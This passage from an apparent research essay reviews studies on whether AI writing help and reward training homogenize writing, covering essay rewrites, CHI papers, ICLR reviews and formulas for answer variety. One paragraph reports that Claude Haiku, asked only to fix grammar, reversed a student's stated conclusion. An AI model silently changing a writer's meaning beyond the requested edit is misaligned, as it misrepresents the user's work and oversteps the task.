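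Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing how a rubric affects variety. It is not a clean test, because at most the top quarter could earn the originality bonus, while anyone who met the rubric's standard could earn the other bonus. The pitch rubric also rewarded clear information about the camera, and everyone worked from the same list of features.

The bonus seems to have worked partly by changing how much people copied. The median person writing pitches to the rubric took 87% of their phrases from the AI, compared with 67% for those aiming at originality. In the story experiment, people who copied less than the median wrote stories about as varied as those of people without AI, even though they asked it for help about three times each. But people chose how much to copy, and having an unusual idea might lead someone both to copy less and to write something different.

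The same problem affects part of *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026). In that study, 100 people wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and 55 of them could use GPT-4o mini. About half of the 55 used it only for facts or advice, or hardly at all, and their essays resembled those of people without access. The other half had it generate much of the text, and their essays clustered together. They said the writing was less creative and less in their own voice, but they were just as satisfied with it.

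The heavy users' essays also took a neutral position 69% more often than those from the group without AI. Abdulhai and colleagues think the AI changed people's conclusions. It may have, but people with no strong opinion about money and happiness might also be the most willing to let AI write the essay. Nobody assigned participants to heavy use, so the experiment can't separate these explanations.

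### What people ask the AI to do

A second experiment by Abdulhai and colleagues avoids this problem, because people and models revised the same drafts. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, 86 students wrote essays about self-driving cars, received comments from an expert and revised their work. The researchers later gave the original drafts and comments to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

The students' own revisions were small and changed their essays in different directions. The models' revisions were larger and mostly shifted the essays in the same direction, even though the models came from three companies. On a two-dimensional map of the embeddings, the essays revised by the models ended up in an area where none of the students' essays had been. The models cut pronouns by 40% to 60% in general revisions, and by 31% to 56% even when told to make only minimal edits.

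Some of the edits changed what the writer meant. One student concluded that the perks of self-driving cars "do not outweigh the persistent cons". When asked only to correct the grammar, Claude Haiku wrote that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, which draws on four studies, however, reports that when models polish a text, they make writing styles more alike but keep the core content. Both findings could be right, since changing one clause can reverse an essay's conclusion but leave its subject and most of its points intact.

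These edits seem to move writing toward typical AI prose rather than toward the canon, but some measures don't distinguish between the two. For example, the models used more nouns, and canonical novels are also noun-heavy.

The instruction can matter as much as the model. Inoshita, Omura and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?*, had GPT-5 mini rewrite 1,375 student essays three times each. It received a request to improve the essay, a request to strengthen the argument and add counterarguments, or permission to rewrite it freely. GPT-5 then scored the originals and the rewrites on five features of structure. The researchers measured homogenization as the share of the original variance that disappeared:

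$$H = 1 - \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{rewritten}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{original}}}$$

For instance, the standard deviation for cohesion (how well the parts of an essay connect) fell from 0.47 to 0.22 when the request was just to improve the essay, which gives an $H$ of 0.78. A negative $H$ means the essays became more different from one another.

| Feature | Improve | Strengthen the argument | Rewrite freely |
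|---|---|---|---|
| Cohesion | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Originality of structure | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.52 |
| Depth of argument | 0.47 | −0.89 | 0.52 |
| Range of viewpoints | −0.30 | −0.04 | −0.46 |
| Movement between abstract and concrete | −0.36 | −0.41 | −0.31 |

Average quality rose from 2.69 out of 6 to between 4.23 and 4.74. Most of the convergence in cohesion came from weak essays catching up. When the request was simply to improve the essay, the least cohesive third rose from 2.09 to 4.07, while the most cohesive third rose from 3.49 to 4.12. Few teachers would object to this kind of convergence. The scores for original structure are more worrying, because the 34 most original essays fell from 2.86 to 2.05 even though the average rose.

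The same model, working on the same essays, made their depth of argument more alike with two of the instructions and much less alike with the third. Whether a model homogenizes texts therefore depends at least partly on the instructions it is given.

These results all depend on GPT-5's scores for text written by a smaller model from the same family. Equal scores also don't show that two essays are similar, since both could get 4 for cohesion and have nothing else in common. No students took part in the rewriting, so the experiment can't answer the question in the paper's title about their thinking.

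### One assistant or two

If a single assistant draws everyone toward the same ideas, adding a second might counter that effect. In *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance*, Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues (2026) had people write two short essays with no AI, with one assistant, or with two assistants in different roles. For creative essays, one of the two commented on imagination and voice and the other on craft and structure. The assistants gave comments of up to 50 words and were supposed to suggest improvements, not write the essay.

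The average similarity between ideas in different people's essays was 0.735 without AI, 0.748 with one assistant and 0.737 with two. GPT-5.2 rated the essays' quality 0.33 points higher on a five-point scale with one assistant and 0.23 points higher with two.

The increase in similarity with one assistant was small but statistically significant ($p = 0.033$). The direct comparison between one assistant and two fell just short of significance ($p = 0.065$), so it doesn't establish that the second assistant prevented the increase. The researchers also excluded 172 of the 419 people they recruited, mostly because of failed attention checks or very short essays, and this could have made the groups less comparable.

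If the second assistant did help, it was probably not because of a greater variety of models, since each group as a whole used the same two. People with one assistant were randomly given either Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.2, and people with two had both. The different roles, or just having two opinions to choose between, seem more likely to have mattered. But people with two assistants more often felt overwhelmed or confused.

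### Published research

Short experiments with paid volunteers may exaggerate homogenization, since people who care about their work have more reason to edit it. In *How Did Writing Change At CHI?*, Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues (2026) looked for homogenization in 14,262 papers published between 1982 and 2026 at CHI, a large conference on human-computer interaction. They treat 2024 as the first year when authors could have widely used AI writing tools.

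Their results are mostly evidence against homogenization. A standard measure of vocabulary variety rose by 19% between 2021–2023 and 2024–2026, and sentence lengths didn't become more uniform. But these measures describe variety within each paper, and papers with rich vocabularies could still sound like one another.

Kosch and colleagues therefore also measured what share of four-word phrases appeared in more than one paper, using samples of 25 papers per year. The share had stayed between 0.37% and 0.41% for about a decade. It rose slightly to between 0.42% and 0.45% from 2021 to 2025, then returned to 0.39% in 2026. AI is unlikely to explain this rise, because it began three years too early and ended when AI use was presumably at its highest. Papers could still have become more alike in their ideas, which this measure would not detect.

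Some signs of AI use also faded quickly. The word "delve" appeared 0.07 times per 10,000 words in 2022, 0.64 times in 2024 and 0.06 times in 2026. Authors may have learned to delete it, or newer models may use it less. But "underscore" kept becoming more common.

Utami and Sasano (2026), in *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?*, tested whether research writing still carries traces of the author's first language. They trained programs to identify which of eight language groups an abstract's authors belonged to. Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The better program was right for 72.8% of abstracts published up to 2015, 65.0% of those from 2016 to 2022, and 63.3% of those from 2023 to 2025. Only the first drop was statistically significant.

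The traces therefore faded mostly before ChatGPT, around the time neural machine translation became widely available. Some of the decline may have other causes, such as changes in topic, and the researchers had to infer authors' first languages from their names and institutions. Abstracts by Chinese authors remained about as easy to identify as before.

AI could still have a larger effect in the future. When Utami and Sasano had GPT-4o rewrite the oldest abstracts, the same program's score, which combines two kinds of accuracy, fell from 0.73 to 0.46. They treat this drop as an upper limit, because most researchers don't let a model rewrite everything.

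AI may also be changing the criteria researchers use to judge one another's work. An AI detector flagged 21% of the reviews for the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference as machine-generated. Abdulhai and colleagues compared about 18,000 reviews of 9,000 papers, with one human review and one flagged review for each paper. The flagged reviews gave scores about a point higher, and they focused less on clarity and significance and more on reproducibility and scalability. If a few models write many of the reviews, many papers are in effect judged by the same rubric, which nobody at the conference chose.

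### Reward training or ordinary fine-tuning

How much writers edit or copy a model's suggestions affects how similar their final texts are, but it doesn't explain why the suggestions are alike. Accepting first drafts can't be the only cause of convergence, because Doshi and Hauser's writers received only ideas, and Kumar and colleagues' assistants were supposed to offer only comments.

Reward training could explain why InstructGPT reduced variety more than GPT-3 did, but so could the fine-tuning on example answers that developers usually do first. InstructGPT was also a newer model and may have differed from GPT-3 in other ways.

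Evidence about the separate training stages is mixed. According to the summary in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Kirk and colleagues found that reward training reduced the variety of summaries but made no meaningful difference to variety when models followed general instructions. Karouzos and colleagues found that some model families lost the most variety during fine-tuning on examples, and others during preference training.

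The paper's own experiments concern fine-tuning on examples. They measure variety by the collision probability, which is the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt are identical. If a model gives answer $a$ with probability $q(a)$ and people give it with probability $p(a)$, the ratio between the two collision probabilities is

$$R = \frac{\sum_a q(a)^2}{\sum_a p(a)^2}$$

A model is less varied than people if the ratio $R$ is above 1, and more varied if it is below 1. Suppose 80% of people answer yes to a survey question and 20% answer no. Two people then agree with probability $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$. A model that answers yes 95% of the time understates this variation. Two of its answers match with probability 0.905, so $R$ is 1.33. A model that splits its answers evenly overstates the variation, and its $R$ is 0.74.

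Before fine-tuning, three of the four small models tested had typical ratios of 1.6 to 2.9 on real survey questions. After fine-tuning on enough human answers, all four were close to 1. On programming problems, they started between 0.74 and 1.64 and also moved toward 1, some from above and some from below. The paper proves why this should happen. The gap between the model's collision probability $C(q)$ and people's, $C(p)$, has a limit:

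$$|C(p) - C(q)| \le \sqrt{\text{KL}(p \,\|\, q)}$$

The term on the right measures how much worse the model predicts human answers than a perfect model would. As the model predicts them better, the variety of its answers has to approach the variety of human answers.

Fine-tuning doesn't inherently make a model less varied. With enough data, it reproduces the variety of the examples. Stories are much more complex than survey answers and short programs, though, so the amount of data that is enough for those may not be enough for fiction. A model that learned to predict the ten anthologized stories perfectly would be as varied as those ten stories, which are much less varied than fiction in general but don't all follow one formula. Fine-tuning could contribute to sameness in chatbots if the example answers are all written in a similar style.

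Training against a reward instead aims to raise a score, which can make a model's stories more alike. Suppose a model writes four kinds of story equally often, and a rubric scores them 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. Under the earlier formula for the ideal trained model, with $\beta$ at 0.1, their shares become 64%, 24%, 9% and 3%. The chance that two randomly chosen stories are of the same kind rises from 25% to 48%.

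Variety falls even if the rubric correctly ranks the best kind of story highest. A faulty rubric reduces variety in the same way but favours the wrong stories, and a rater's typicality bias would favour the most familiar ones. Developers can limit this loss of variety by choosing a larger $\beta$ or by rewarding variety directly, but better criteria alone won't remove it.

### Many people using one model

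Texts could also converge just because many people use the same model, however its developers trained it. Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, work this out mathematically. They describe each author's style as a set of probabilities, such as how often the author uses certain words or sentence patterns. In the simplest version with personal preferences, author $i$'s style $p_i$ changes with each use of the model:

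$$p_i^{t+1} = (1-\alpha)\,p_i^t + \alpha\left[(1-\lambda)\,r_i + \lambda q\right]$$

Here $r_i$ is the style the author prefers, $q$ is the model's style, $\alpha$ is how quickly the author adapts, and $\lambda$ is the pressure to conform. Over time, the author's style settles at $(1-\lambda)r_i + \lambda q$. Suppose one author prefers to open 60% of paragraphs with a concrete detail, another prefers 20%, and the model does it 50% of the time. If $\lambda$ is 0.5, the authors settle at 55% and 35%. The gap between them halves, and this would happen whatever the model's rate was.

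A shared model can make writers more alike even without reward training, and even if its style is excellent. If developers keep retraining it on what its users write, the shared style changes, but the gap between two authors still halves. A model that adapts to each user can preserve more differences between them.

Thejaswi and colleagues also consider why writers might conform too much. An author who adopts the common style gains clarity or approval, but other people bear part of the loss when a distinctive voice disappears. Everyone can therefore make a sensible choice and still end up with less variety than they would collectively want. Doshi and Hauser describe their results as a similar social dilemma.

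This theory uses simulated authors, so it shows what could happen, and the experiments support it only in part. Writers who shared GPT-3 did not become significantly more alike, and even those who used InstructGPT kept their own habits in the sentences they wrote themselves. But they used the models for only a few essays, while the theory is about repeated use. The fading of first-language traces after 2016 fits the theory better, since translation software also gave many researchers the same tool.

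### The bearing on learned rubrics

These studies show that AI assistance often makes texts more alike, though people can undo much of the effect. Only some of the evidence suggests that the reward is a cause. The strongest such evidence is the difference between GPT-3 and InstructGPT, followed by the greater similarity of pitches written to a rubric. None of the studies trained a model on a rubric learned from celebrated works and then measured the variety of its writing, so they can't show that such rubrics make texts more alike.

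The models that Rajendhran and colleagues trained on fiction would allow a more direct test, because they all started from the same original model. Researchers could have each model write 50 stories for the same prompt, then compare how similar those stories are to one another with how similar 50 stories by different people are. If the stories from the model trained only on the rubric varied much less than the original model's, the reward would be the likely cause. Results from the model trained only to predict human stories would be harder to interpret, because its stories are barely coherent and could therefore differ greatly from one another.
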